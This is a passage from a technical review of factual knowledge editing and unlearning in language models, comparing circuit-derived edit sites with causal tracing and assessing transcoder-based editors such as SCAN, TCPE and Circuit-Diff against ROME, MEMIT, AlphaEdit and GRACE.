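Causal tracing and the gradient methods rank parts of a model by how much they affect its answer. Another approach is to work out what each part does when the model recalls a fact, and edit only the parts with a particular function. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches using the same kind of fine-tuning and the same number of trainable parameters. It is probably the closest published test of circuit-derived sites against causal tracing, although its circuits consist of whole MLP layers and attention heads, not transcoder features.

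### Looking up a fact and extracting the answer

Guo and colleagues divide recall into two stages, much as Meng and colleagues did. In the lookup stage, MLP layers at the subject's tokens add properties of the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower's location. In the extraction stage, attention heads and later MLP layers turn the relevant property into a prediction.

Suppose an edit changes only the extraction components, so that they produce "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The vector at "Tower" still contains the information about Paris, and different components could extract it when the question has another format. An edit to the lookup layers would change that information before any later component used it.

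Guo and colleagues call methods that measure only the effect on the output "output tracing". Examples are causal tracing and attribution patching, a faster method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping activations. They expected these methods to favour extraction components, which many facts share and which affect the answer directly, over the more spread-out lookup layers.

### Finding the lookup layers

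The first dataset links 1,567 athletes to basketball, baseball or football. Guo and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations at a given layer. They identified the lookup layers as those where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Some attention heads after layer 2 also affected the information about an athlete's sport, but they left these heads out because they might have had other roles.

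CounterFact has too many different answers for such probes, so they used path patching, which corrupts the signal that one component sends to another and leaves the other connections intact. They first corrupted the direct path from each attention head and MLP layer to the output, and measured how much the gap between the scores of the correct answer and a wrong one changed. The components with large effects formed the extraction stage. They then corrupted the paths from each MLP layer to those components, and counted a layer as part of the lookup stage if the gap changed by more than 0.02. In Gemma-2-9B, this selected layers 3–5, 7–10 and 14–17.

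Transcoder circuits combine the two criteria. They follow intermediate steps, as path patching does, but pruning tends to keep the features that most influence the answer. SCAN's filter for features active at the last subject token should move the site towards the lookup stage. If Guo and colleagues are right, this filter could matter more than the transcoder.

### A comparison with equal numbers of parameters

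Guo and colleagues edited sets of 16 and 64 facts. They gave each athlete in a set one of the two wrong sports, and each CounterFact subject a false answer. They fine-tuned only the weights at the chosen site, training the model to give the new answers, to answer correctly on other facts from the same dataset, and to predict ordinary text well.

The lookup, output-tracing and random sites had the same number of trainable parameters. Two larger sites, all the MLP layers and the whole model, served as further baselines. The researchers tuned the learning rate and the weight on the new answers separately for the lookup site, the causal tracing site and the whole model, without looking at paraphrases or multiple-choice questions. Separate tuning is fairer than using settings that suit only one site, but the random and attribution-patching sites reused settings tuned for other sites and may have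 done worse as a result.

With tuned settings, results on the edit prompt no longer differed much between the sites. For 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma-7B, edits made with the best learning rate produced the new answer 99.9% of the time at the lookup site and 100% at the causal tracing site. Accuracy on facts that should not change was 98.0% and 98.2%, respectively.

### Paraphrases and multiple-choice questions

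The paper's first version gives detailed figures for 16 CounterFact edits in Gemma-2-9B. The table's first three columns show how often the edited model still gave the old answer, so lower is better. The other columns show accuracy on neighbouring facts, on the rest of the dataset and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. All figures are percentages.

| Site | Edit prompt | Paraphrase | Multiple choice | Neighbours | Other facts | MMLU |
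|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.0 | 3.5 | 29.5 | 73.3 | 96.5 | 69.1 |
| Causal tracing | 0.0 | 3.2 | 48.1 | 73.6 | 97.3 | 69.2 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 28.6 | 94.4 | 68.1 | 97.4 | 69.1 |
| Random components | 0.0 | 15.9 | 65.1 | 75.7 | 97.9 | 69.0 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 8.3 | 39.0 | 72.5 | 92.7 | 68.8 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 10.4 | 41.1 | 74.6 | 92.0 | 68.2 |

The lookup site and causal tracing scored almost the same on paraphrases and neighbouring facts. They differed by 18.6 points on multiple-choice questions, where the model had to choose between the true answer, the new answer and two other wrong ones. That gap amounts to only about three of the 16 facts.

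The causal tracing site may have tied with the lookup site because the two overlapped, with the causal tracing site containing 36% of the lookup weights in this model. The attribution-patching site contained only 9% of them and did much worse on paraphrases. But training all the MLP layers or the whole model also changed every lookup layer, and the model then gave the old answer more often than after training only the lookup site, on both paraphrases and multiple-choice questions. Freezing the extraction components may therefore have helped by preventing training from making easier changes there instead.

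The difference was larger for athletes. In the first version, which changed 16 athletes' sport to golf in Gemma-7B, the model chose the old sport on 10.8% of multiple-choice questions after lookup edits and on 94.5% after causal tracing edits. But the causal tracing edits had largely failed even on the edit prompt, where the model still gave the old sport 58.6% of the time. That version used one learning rate for every site.

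The later version largely removes this problem by tuning the settings. Averaged over all three models, the model still chose the new sport on multiple-choice questions more than 40 percentage points more often after lookup edits than after edits at the other sites. This is the paper's best evidence that the choice of site matters.

When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every athlete in one sport to golf, most sites performed about equally well. A late component could make this edit by replacing "basketball" with "golf" without identifying the athlete. Changing only some basketball players requires information about who they are, which may be why the lookup layers had a larger advantage on that edit.

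On CounterFact, the later version also reports that lookup edits produced the new answer more often on paraphrases and leaked slightly less to neighbouring facts. This is consistent with the tie in the table, which counts only how often the old answer remained. An edited model could stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and still fail to say that it is in Rome. However, in a test that edited 64 facts in four batches, editing random components worked better on paraphrases than editing the lookup layers.

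Another experiment trained a mask that set some weights to zero and left the rest unchanged, so the sites could be compared with the same number of weights altered. The lookup site again did better on multiple-choice questions, but the sites did not differ significantly on paraphrases or neighbouring facts.

### Evidence from inside the edited models

Guo and colleagues also applied probes to the edited models. After edits at output-tracing sites, probes could still recover nearly all the athletes' old sports from early layers. After lookup edits, probes recovered the new sport from earlier layers and more consistently. Layer order partly explains this difference, because changing a late layer can't alter activations in earlier layers. The probe results therefore confirm that the two kinds of edit changed different stages, but they are weaker evidence that lookup edits are better.

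Relearning tests gave similar results. After retraining on some of the athletes' true sports, models with lookup edits generally recovered less of the other forgotten information than models with causal tracing edits. Several simpler baselines were also competitive.

### The reply to Hase and colleagues

Guo and colleagues agree with much of the earlier criticism of causal tracing. In their tests, editing at output-tracing sites often worked no better than updating the whole model. But they dispute the broader conclusion that localization doesn't help editing, and argue that Hase and colleagues tested the kind of localization that tends to find extraction components.

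The evidence for that tendency varies by method and model. Attribution patching fits the argument well. Its CounterFact site in Gemma-2-9B contained 60% of the weights in extraction MLP layers and 9% of those in lookup layers. Causal tracing's site in the same model contained 30% and 36% respectively, so it didn't favour extraction layers. Causal tracing did mostly select extraction layers for CounterFact in Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B.

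The two studies also differ in that Hase and colleagues compared tracing scores with edit success for each fact, while Guo and colleagues chose one site for a whole set of facts. The lookup result could therefore hold even if locating each fact separately did not help with editing.

Their comparison lacks an important control, an equally large block of early MLP layers chosen without any analysis. The lookup layers for athletes were close to the early layers that MEMIT often edits by default, while the random MLP sites could come from any depth. The advantage may therefore come from editing fairly early MLP layers, which Hase and colleagues also found to work well. Replacing some of Gemma-2-9B's lookup layers with the layers that path patching skipped, such as 6 and 11–13, would test this for CounterFact. If the edits worked equally well, the detailed circuit analysis would have added little.

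### Would the advantage carry over to transcoder features?

Even if the mechanism explains the advantage, that advantage may not extend to smaller sites. A lookup layer handles many subjects and relations, and the experiments don't show whether a few features within it would be a better place to edit. The researchers also found the lookup layers by hand, using probes and a chosen threshold, so automatically pruned circuits could select different components.

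The update rules also differ. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned many facts together while training the model to keep its answers to others, which can repair leakage during the edit and make sites look more alike on neighbouring facts. ROME edits one fact at a time, without training on others.

*Behemoth* (2026), which uses fully synthetic data, suggests that a site that works well with one update rule may be a poor choice for another. Activation patching, the general technique behind causal tracing, pointed to the first MLP block at the subject token, and ROME also worked best there. With fine-tuning, however, editing the last blocks best preserved the model's accuracy.

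On a paraphrase, the model usually has to continue a sentence with the same answer, while on a multiple-choice question it has to choose from a list of answers. Success on multiple-choice questions suggests that an edit has reached information the model can use in several formats. But someone who only needs the edit to hold across ordinary rewordings has less reason to prefer the lookup site.

### Tests where researchers know the storage site

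Later studies have tried to avoid uncertainty about where a model stores a fact by putting the fact in known weights. Most study unlearning, which removes information without supplying a new answer.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on invented facts, changing only a random 10% of their MLP value vectors. They then tried to remove the facts by updating either those vectors or a random set of the same size elsewhere. They tested four unlearning methods on two measures of the balance between forgetting and retention, and found no statistically significant differences (every p-value was above 0.3). For one method on the Llama model, updating the trained vectors scored 0.619 and updating the random set scored 0.625.

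This is strong evidence that the weights where a model learned a fact need not be the best ones to change. It is less direct evidence against the lookup result, because Lee and colleagues sampled both of their sites at random from the whole model, so each should have included early and late layers. Guo and colleagues compared sites with different roles in recall.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reached a more favourable conclusion about localization. They put invented people's personal details into known, randomly chosen weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. A simple gradient method restricted to the correct weights made the models forget the targeted details and retain others better than existing methods did, with only a moderate loss of general ability. Existing methods barely targeted those weights. The best of them scored 0.515 for localization on email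 addresses in the smaller model, where 0.5 means a method cannot distinguish the right weights from the others.

The choice of site may not fully explain the result, because the existing methods also used different update rules. The comparison needs the same simple method applied to a random site of equal size, as Lee and colleagues did. Boglioni and colleagues also used separate weights to store the details to be forgotten and the details to be kept, which makes the correct site unusually safe to change. In an ordinary model, the facts that the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are in Paris may share many weights.

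### Evidence for other sites

Some circuits are harder to edit than the rest of the model. *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu, 2024) divided GPT-2's parameters into a circuit for a classification task and an equally large remainder, then edited each half with the other set to zero. The new answers became more probable in the remainder than in the circuit. Two random halves showed no such difference. But the paper selected circuits for reproducing the model's output, so this doesn't test lookup sites. It also measured only the new answer's probability and didn't test paraphrases or neighbouring facts.

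The distinction between lookup and extraction may also be less clear for newly learned facts. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on invented film facts, then used the fine-tuned weights only at selected tokens. Using them at both the first actor's name and the final token recovered almost all of the fine-tuned performance, and sometimes one of these positions was enough. At the final token, MLP layers near the end of the model helped retrieve the particular new fact. Late layers can therefore learn specific facts as well as extract facts that earlier layers supply.

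A further problem with choosing a site before training is that the important components can change during training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits during fine-tuning and found that the important attention components shifted considerably, while the MLP components stayed fairly stable. They suggest that this stability explains why localization appears to work for knowledge editing. It could also explain part of the lookup site's advantage, since that site contains only MLP layers. But Guo and colleagues found that the lookup site still did better on multiple-choice questions than sites chosen by causal tracing and attribution patching restricted to MLP layers.

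Other unlearning studies disagree about which layers to edit. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) reports that causal tracing at the last subject token often pointed to early MLP layers, but editing them significantly damaged general abilities, so the method edits middle layers in Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.2. *Less is More* (2026) found the best balance of forgetting, retained ability and training cost in the last one or two layers of Llama-3.2-1B. The two studies use different update rules, and late edits may look better when a test checks only the model's output in a familiar format.

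## Complete editing methods built on transcoders

Two published editors use single transcoder features as the edit site, whereas Guo and colleagues used whole layers. Liu and colleagues' SCAN selects features from an attribution graph. TCPE (TransCoder-based Precise Editing) uses whichever features are active in one layer. Both did well against older editors, but the methods in each comparison also differed in much besides the edit site.

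### How SCAN makes an edit

SCAN stores an edit as new decoder vectors for the selected features and trains these vectors for 50 steps on the edit prompt. When the edit applies, SCAN adds the resulting change in the features' output to the model's activations, without changing the model's weights.

The choice of features restricts the edit less than one might expect. With plain gradient descent, every selected feature in a layer moves in the same direction, by an amount proportional to its activation $z_u$:

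$$\hat{f}_u - f_u = z_u\, g$$

Here $g$ is the same vector for all the selected features in that layer. The correction on the edit prompt is therefore

$$\Delta = \sum_u z_u(\hat{f}_u - f_u) = \Big(\sum_u z_u^2\Big)\, g$$

A random set of active features from the same layer would initially push the model in the same direction, differing only in strength, and further training could make up for that difference. So high rewrite success is poor evidence that SCAN found the right features.

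The choice matters more on other prompts. If a feature's activation there is $z'_u$, the model receives this fraction of the original correction:

$$\frac{\sum_u z_u z'_u}{\sum_u z_u^2}$$

If the edit changed 40 equally active features in a layer and the Louvre activates 10 of them just as strongly, the Louvre receives a quarter of the push towards "Rome". ROME's edits also affect other subjects by a similar fraction, and sparse features could make that fraction smaller because two subjects share fewer of them.

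### When SCAN applies an edit

SCAN also checks whether a new prompt seems to concern the edited fact. It builds an attribution graph for the prompt, selects features as before, and compares them with the stored set. It applies the edit only if the Jaccard similarity is above 0.25.

For example, suppose each set has 200 features. If a paraphrase about the Eiffel Tower shares 135 features with the stored set, the two sets contain 265 different features in total. The similarity is 135/265, or 0.51, so SCAN applies the edit. If a question about the Louvre shares only 53, the similarity is 53/347, or 0.15, and SCAN does nothing. Both values are close to the average similarities that Liu and colleagues measured in Gemma2-2B. With sets of this size, SCAN applies an edit only when more than 80 features are shared.

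This check takes a lot of compute because SCAN needs an attribution graph for every prompt. It also looks for features at the last subject token, so using it outside a benchmark would require a way to find the subject in each question. A question about another property of the tower, such as its opening date, could easily trigger the edit.

### Results after 1,000 edits

Liu and colleagues made 1,000 sequential edits with each method, using batches of 100 for the methods that can edit in batches. They scored the results by the stricter top-choice rules. The table gives the percentages on CounterFact for rewrites, paraphrases and locality, in that order.

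| Method | Gemma2-2B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 100 / 89.3 / 92.0 | 100 / 98.3 / 93.0 | 100 / 86.7 / 95.1 |
| MELO | 69.9 / 42.0 / 45.6 | 88.0 / 32.5 / 64.6 | 90.1 / 59.7 / 48.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 55.4 / 18.4 / 32.6 | 91.9 / 25.9 / 74.5 | 97.7 / 39.6 / 45.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 44.3 / 11.1 / 11.8 | 6.2 / 3.1 / 5.1 | 37.2 / 12.6 / 2.0 |
| MEMIT | 5.0 / 2.8 / 4.4 | 9.3 / 5.4 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.6 |
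| GRACE | 100 / 0.4 / 99.8 | 100 / 0.7 / 100 | 100 / 1.0 / 99.8 |

SCAN is the only method with high scores on all three measures. It also did well on zsRE, where its paraphrase success was between 91.1% and 97.9% and its locality was at least 99.9%, although zsRE's unrelated questions make high locality easy. AlphaEdit came closer to SCAN on zsRE, scoring 96.8 / 77.4 / 87.5 on the three measures in Qwen3-8B.

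On WikiFactDiff, SCAN's paraphrase success was between 87.5% and 93.3%. Its locality was about 90%, lower than GRACE's or MELO's in all three models. In the much smaller Llama3.2-1B, SCAN still scored 99.1 / 82.6 / 92.4 on CounterFact. None of these tests covered entailed facts, such as the Eiffel Tower now being in Italy.

Liu and colleagues also tested general ability after up to 3,000 edits, using six benchmarks that included school mathematics, science questions and the MMLU exam. Models edited with SCAN kept their original performance, while the accuracy of models edited with MEMIT or a related method, RECT, fell towards zero after 2,000 edits.

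### GRACE and the problem of averaging

GRACE is a useful comparison because it also leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies edits selectively. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attach a list of edits to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key (a saved activation from the edit prompt), a value (a trained replacement for the layer's output) and a radius around the key. If a new activation falls within the nearest key's radius, GRACE substitutes the stored value. Otherwise, the layer works as usual.

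When a new edit falls close to an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE widens that key's radius instead of adding a new key. If the answers differ, it shrinks the existing key's radius and adds a key for the new edit. Reusing keys let it store 1,000 edits with 137 keys in one test on zsRE questions.

On CounterFact in Gemma2-2B, GRACE scored 100% on edit prompts, 0.37% on paraphrases and 99.8% on locality. It had memorised the edit prompts and almost nothing else. The ordinary mean of these scores is 66.7, which would place GRACE second behind SCAN. Liu and colleagues use the harmonic mean:

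$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{0.37} + \frac{1}{99.8}} \approx 1.1$$

This puts GRACE last of the seven methods tested, below even MEMIT, which scored 3.8. The harmonic mean rightly penalises an edit that fails on nearly every paraphrase, but it ranks a working model with 1,000 memorised sentences below one that has lost most of its knowledge. The three separate scores are more informative than either average.

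GRACE's low paraphrase score may be partly due to its settings. Liu and colleagues used a radius of 1 in all three models, even though distances between activations can differ greatly across models. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that a larger radius made edits apply to more paraphrases but also interfere more with other inputs.

The position of the edit probably matters too. In left-to-right language models, GRACE replaces the vector at the prompt's final token, and that vector depends on the wording of the whole prompt. SCAN compares features at the last subject token, where the activations depend only on the subject's name and the text before it. A version of GRACE that looked up its keys at the last subject token might handle paraphrases much better without a transcoder.

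### AlphaEdit: the same site with another update rule

AlphaEdit and MEMIT let us compare update rules, because Liu and colleagues ran both at layers 4 to 8 and at the last subject token. AlphaEdit starts from MEMIT's update and restricts it to directions that ordinary keys hardly use. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix $K_0$, and compute a projection $P$ that maps those keys to almost zero. Adding $\Delta P$ to the weights then leaves their outputs almost unchanged:

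$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 \approx WK_0$$

For example, suppose ordinary keys have two components and the second is always zero. If the Eiffel Tower's key is (3, 1), AlphaEdit writes the new fact using only the second component. This update doesn't affect the Louvre, whose key is (3, 0), whereas an update that used both components could. The restriction makes a new fact harder to write if the subject's key lies almost entirely in the ordinary directions, because little of the key is left to use.

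After the 1,000 edits on CounterFact, AlphaEdit's rewrite success in Gemma2-2B was 55.4%, compared with 5.0% for MEMIT. In Llama3.1-8B-Instruct it was 97.7%, compared with zero for MEMIT. Both methods edited the same layers and token, so the edit site can't explain these gaps. The methods also used different learning rates and different limits on the size of each change, so the projection may not account for the whole difference.

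MEMIT's failure here doesn't mean that layers 4 to 8 are a bad place to edit. In a batch-editing comparison, *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026) reports MEMIT scores of 94.6 / 69.6 / 88.3 on CounterFact after 2,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter model. MEMIT can write many facts at once, but when it edits repeatedly, its changes seem to accumulate and damage the model.

Fang and colleagues saw the same damage when they made 2,000 edits to LLaMA3 in batches of 100. On CounterFact, MEMIT scored 65.7 / 64.7 / 51.6 and AlphaEdit scored 98.9 / 94.2 / 67.9. MEMIT's figures are far higher than the near-zero ones for Llama3.1, but Fang and colleagues used Meng and colleagues' lenient scoring, which only compares the probabilities of two answers. A model that had lost all its knowledge would score about 50% by chance under this scoring and close to zero under the top-choice rule.

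The collapse also depends on the model. In GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.6 / 95.5 / 63.6 after the same 2,000 edits. Comparing SCAN with MEMIT in a model that MEMIT has already broken therefore gives almost no information about edit sites. Making each edit on a fresh copy of the model would avoid this problem.

### How much of SCAN's lead comes from its trigger

Liu and colleagues also measured how often the feature overlap fell on the correct side of the 0.25 threshold in 1,000 CounterFact cases. These rates are close to SCAN's final scores.

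| | Gemma2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases that pass the threshold | 93.8% | 99.2% |
| SCAN's paraphrase success | 89.3% | 98.3% |
| Neighbouring facts that stay below it | 92.1% | 93.1% |
| SCAN's locality | 92.0% | 93.0% |

The match is especially close for locality. In Gemma2-2B, 7.9% of neighbouring prompts passed the threshold, and 8.0% received a different answer after editing. If the two tests used the same prompts, the edit changed the model's answer nearly every time it was wrongly applied. SCAN's locality would then come almost entirely from the trigger, and the edited features would have done little to protect neighbouring facts.

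The trigger is made of transcoder features, which counts in favour of using transcoders to recognise when an edit applies, but recognising a fact is a different task from storing a new one. Recognition is also fairly easy on CounterFact, where searching each prompt for "Eiffel Tower" might work about as well.

Leaving the weights untouched also means that the model is exactly the original one when no edit is active, so damage from edits can't build up over time. This probably explains the general-ability results, since a mathematics problem would rarely share enough features with a stored fact to trigger an edit. But untouched weights don't guarantee good locality. MELO keeps the original weights too, and switches on small trained additions when a prompt is close enough to a stored vector. Its locality on CounterFact was only 45.6% in Gemma2-2B, perhaps because it activated its edits too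 readily.

SCAN's edit site could still have contributed, particularly to paraphrase success, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it separately. They never ran SCAN with random active features, or with features from layers that causal tracing had selected, while keeping the same trigger. Nobody else appears to have published such a comparison either. Liu and colleagues did compare feature filters, but they measured overlap between prompts, not editing results for each filter. *Circuit-Diff* also combines transcoders with factual edits, but it makes the edits with MEMIT and uses the transcoder to inspect them.

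### Where SCAN's features lie

In both Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B, the features in SCAN's circuits mostly fall into two separate peaks, one in shallow layers at the last subject token and the other in deeper layers at the final token. Liu and colleagues interpret this to mean that shallow layers represent the subject, while later layers combine it with the relation and retrieve the answer.

Causal tracing identified the same two positions in GPT-2 XL. This agreement is encouraging because the methods work so differently, but their results match less clearly on depth. At the last subject token, tracing effects peaked at layer 15 of 48, which is deeper than the word "shallow" suggests.

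Part of that difference may come from the models or from what each method measures. Causal tracing measures how much a restored state changes the answer, whereas Liu and colleagues count features. A layer with many weak features can have the highest count even if a few strong features elsewhere affect the answer more.

The features that SCAN keeps after filtering lie mostly in shallow layers. MEMIT and AlphaEdit edited layers 4 to 8 at the same token, so the sites probably overlap a good deal. This is another reason to doubt that the choice of site explains much of the 95-point gap in rewrite success between SCAN and MEMIT in Gemma2-2B.

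### TCPE: a ROME edit inside a transcoder

Xue, Bolik and colleagues (2026), in *Precise and Interpretable Editing of Code Knowledge in Large Language Models*, take a different approach. Their method, TCPE, removes one MLP layer from the model and permanently puts a transcoder in its place. It then applies ROME's rank-one update to the transcoder's decoder matrix, but changes only the columns for features that are active on the edit prompt:

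$$W'_{\mathrm{dec}}[:,m] = W_{\mathrm{dec}}[:,m] + \Delta W[:,m] \quad \text{for } m \in S$$

$S$ is the set of features whose activations exceed a chosen threshold, and all other columns stay unchanged. Unlike SCAN, TCPE doesn't need a trigger or a stored list of edits.

Sparse features give this method an advantage. ROME's formula takes account of how features vary together, so it can also change the columns of features that are inactive on the edit prompt. Because those features contribute nothing on that prompt, changing their columns doesn't help the edit there, but it can affect other prompts on which they are active. Leaving the columns unchanged avoids these side effects without weakening the edit. This is much less useful in an ordinary MLP layer, where a larger share of neurons is active. In tests by Xue and colleagues, an edit prompt gave positive activations to about 5,514 of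 the layer's 11,008 MLP neurons, but to only 117 of 16,384 transcoder features.

TCPE doesn't use a circuit, however. Xue and colleagues chose layer 19 partly because their own version of causal tracing pointed to the middle layers. Within that layer they selected features by activation alone, without checking whether a feature influenced the answer. A feature could activate strongly on a prompt but have little effect on the model's output.

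### Correcting translations from Java to D

Xue and colleagues mainly tested TCPE on code. They asked CodeLlama-7b-Instruct to translate 600 Java functions into D, a less common programming language, and ran ten tests on each translation. They grouped the failures by error message and edited the model to correct four common types. One error occurred because D uses a different number type for string lengths, and the model often left out the explicit conversion this requires.

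TCPE raised accuracy from 57.5% to 64.0%, or from 345 correct functions to 384. Replacing the MLP layer with the transcoder raised it to 58.3% before any edit, so the edits added 34 correct functions. A ROME edit to the original model left accuracy almost unchanged at 57.3%. Adding examples of corrected code to the prompt raised it to 61.3%.

The comparison with ROME changes several things at once, because TCPE used a transcoder, updated fewer units, and had different learning rates, size limits and example texts. A transcoder as wide as the original MLP layer also reached 63.0%, so extra width seems to have mattered little. Applying ROME's full update to the same transcoder with the same settings would show how much selecting the active features helps, but that test is missing.

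Xue and colleagues did vary which features TCPE updated. These are the results with 16,384 features:

| Features updated | Number | Target errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation above 0.2 | 34 | 24.3% | 61.5% |
| Activation above 0.1 | 69 | 32.9% | 64.0% |
| Activation above 0.05 | 98 | 35.0% | 62.3% |
| Activation above 0 | 147 | 32.9% | 61.8% |
| Activation at most 0.1 | 16,315 | 7.1% | 59.5% |
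| Activation exactly 0 | 16,237 | 1.4% | 58.5% |

A few strongly active features are enough to make these edits. But the headline accuracy of 64.0% is the best result from eight thresholds tried on the same 600 functions. The other seven gave between 61.5% and 62.5%, so the advantage of one threshold over another may not carry over to new functions.

The bottom rows are weaker evidence than they seem for Xue and colleagues' conclusion that inactive features carry little or none of the relevant knowledge. The layer's output is the sum of the decoder columns, each multiplied by its feature's activation, so changing a column whose activation is zero can't alter the output on the edit prompt. The edit would fail whatever knowledge the feature carried. A much better test of how to select features would compare updates to equal numbers of strongly active features, randomly chosen active features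 and features from an attribution graph.

Transcoder features were easier to understand than MLP neurons. In a blind test, Xue and colleagues found a clear pattern in 33 of 50 features but only 4 of 50 neurons. For the string-length error, 57 features were active, and the strongest responded to pieces of code such as "str" and "string". Readable features make an edit easier to inspect, although a feature for strings in general is not specific to one error about their length.

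### TCPE on ordinary facts

A smaller experiment used TCPE to edit facts in Llama-2-7b. It is more relevant to choosing edit sites than the SCAN comparison in one respect, because all the methods changed weights and none had a trigger to protect other facts. The scores are percentages for rewrites, paraphrases and specificity.

| Method | CounterFact | zsRE | Units updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCPE | 99.5 / 49.1 / 62.5 | 97.8 / 50.1 / 70.9 | 30–50 |
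| ROME | 99.5 / 59.7 / 46.9 | 97.7 / 56.5 / 49.7 | 11,008 |
| MEMIT | 99.2 / 63.1 / 43.3 | 97.2 / 55.9 / 46.1 | 55,040 |
| PMET | 99.1 / 51.8 / 58.7 | 96.9 / 57.3 / 64.6 | 55,040 |

On CounterFact, TCPE scored 15.6 points higher than ROME on specificity but 10.6 points lower on paraphrase success. The same trade-off appeared on zsRE. If a paraphrase activates somewhat different features from the edit prompt, changing 30 to 50 features may not fully carry the edit over to it. That would also explain the better specificity, since the edit would affect neighbouring facts less too. Someone who cares most about preserving neighbouring facts might accept this trade-off, but TCPE is not a general improvement over ROME.

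Xue and colleagues attribute ROME's low specificity to MLP neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The PMET results make this explanation less convincing. PMET is a method related to MEMIT that separates the MLP layer's contribution from attention's when it computes an edit. It updated 55,040 ordinary neurons and still reached a specificity of 58.7% on CounterFact, with slightly better paraphrase success than TCPE. Most of the gain in specificity over ROME was therefore possible without a transcoder.

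The baselines also used settings from earlier work, while TCPE had its own learning rate and size limit and always edited layer 19. Differences in layer or edit strength could account for some of the trade-off. Running ROME on the original MLP at layer 19, with its strength adjusted to match TCPE's paraphrase success, would show whether edits to sparse features still leak less.

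## What transcoder circuits show before and after an edit

SCAN draws a circuit for the old answer and uses it to decide what to change. *Circuit-Diff* first edits the fact with MEMIT, then draws the attribution graph again and treats the features that changed as the ones connected with the fact. If those features were also good places to edit, circuits from edited models could guide later edits.

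### Comparing the two graphs

The experiments use Gemma-2-2B and a cross-layer transcoder with about 426,000 features. MEMIT writes one fact into layers 3 to 10, which the researchers chose with causal tracing. They build one graph before the edit, tracing influence on the old answer, and one after it, tracing influence on the new answer. Both graphs use the same prompt and transcoder so that features can be matched between them. A feature has "appeared" if it was inactive at a given token before the edit and active afterwards, and "disappeared" if the reverse happened.

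These labels cover far too many features. Across 500 CounterFact edits, 94.4% of the features in the edited model's graph had newly appeared, while 27.2% of those in the original graph had disappeared. The edited model's graph must therefore be much larger, because most of the original features survive but make up less than 6% of it. The edit seems to switch on a great many features, most of which probably have little to do with the new answer.

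*Circuit-Diff* therefore uses neighbouring facts as a control. An edit to the Eiffel Tower's location should not change the Louvre's, so any change in activation on the Louvre prompt counts as background. The filter takes the 99th percentile of these changes over the neighbouring prompts and keeps only the features whose activation changed by more than that on the edited prompt. For example, if the 99th percentile is 0.8, the filter drops a feature that rises from 0 to 0.5 and keeps one that rises from 0 to 3.

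With the filter, the share of features that had appeared fell to 14.0%, and the share that had disappeared fell to 3.2%. The remaining features also mattered more to the answer. They were two to three times as common among the most influential features as in the whole graph, while without the filter they were slightly rarer there than chance would predict. But the researchers didn't tune the percentile systematically, and the filter depends on how well the edit worked, since an edit that leaks badly to the Louvre raises the threshold and could exclude features that belong to the fact.

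### Patching the selected features

To test whether the selected features affect the answer, the researchers changed them in the unedited model. They took the features that appeared after the edit, set them to multiples of their activation in the edited model, and checked whether the new answer's logit rose. They set the features that disappeared after the edit to zero or to negative values and checked whether the old answer's logit fell. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. The logits here are centred, meaning the average over all tokens has been subtracted.

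They ranked the features mainly by how much their influence on the answer had changed, and patched the top 5% together. For comparison, they patched the same number of features with the highest influence in the whole graph. The table gives the change in the centred logit over 24 edits.

| Aim | Filter | Selected features | Top-influence features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer | Off | 9.98 | 5.90 |
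| Raise the new answer | On | 8.16 | 4.94 |
| Lower the old answer | Off | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer | On | −24.8 | −35.3 |

The selected features were clearly better than the top-influence features at raising the new answer. In a closer comparison on 12 edits, without the filter, they did better on 9 to 11 of the edits at every set size. The two rankings were about equal at lowering the old answer, and the influence ranking did better with the filter on. An ordinary attribution graph of the unedited model already gives the influence ranking, so making an edit first helps little in finding the features behind the old answer, "Paris".

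These effect sizes are best-case figures because the researchers tried activations up to eight times the original strength and several ranges of layers, then reported the best setting for each set of features. Single features rarely changed the answer much, and for single features the influence ranking usually did at least as well.

The advantage in raising the new answer is also less useful for choosing an edit site than it looks. The features come from a model that MEMIT has already edited to answer "Rome", so patching them into the original model partly repeats that edit. Someone choosing where to make the first edit doesn't yet have the edited model's graph.

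### From Paris to Rome

Most of the features that disappeared after the edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome were at the final token in layers 15 to 25, where the model reads out its answer. The top feature promotes French tokens and responds to text about the Grand Palais in Paris. Others respond to the French Revolution or promote the names of French ports.

The features that appeared fell into two groups. One was in late layers at the final token and included features for Roman antiquity, Romulus and Remus, and rival popes in Rome and Avignon. The other was at the last subject token in layers 7 to 10, within the range MEMIT had edited.

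A circuit drawn after an edit partly reflects the edit itself, so the second group is not evidence that a fact about Rome belongs in layers 7 to 10. The transcoder's weights are the same in both graphs, so its features can change only if their input vectors change. Those vectors changed because MEMIT had edited the layers below. If MEMIT had edited layers 12 to 16 instead, a similar group would probably have appeared there.

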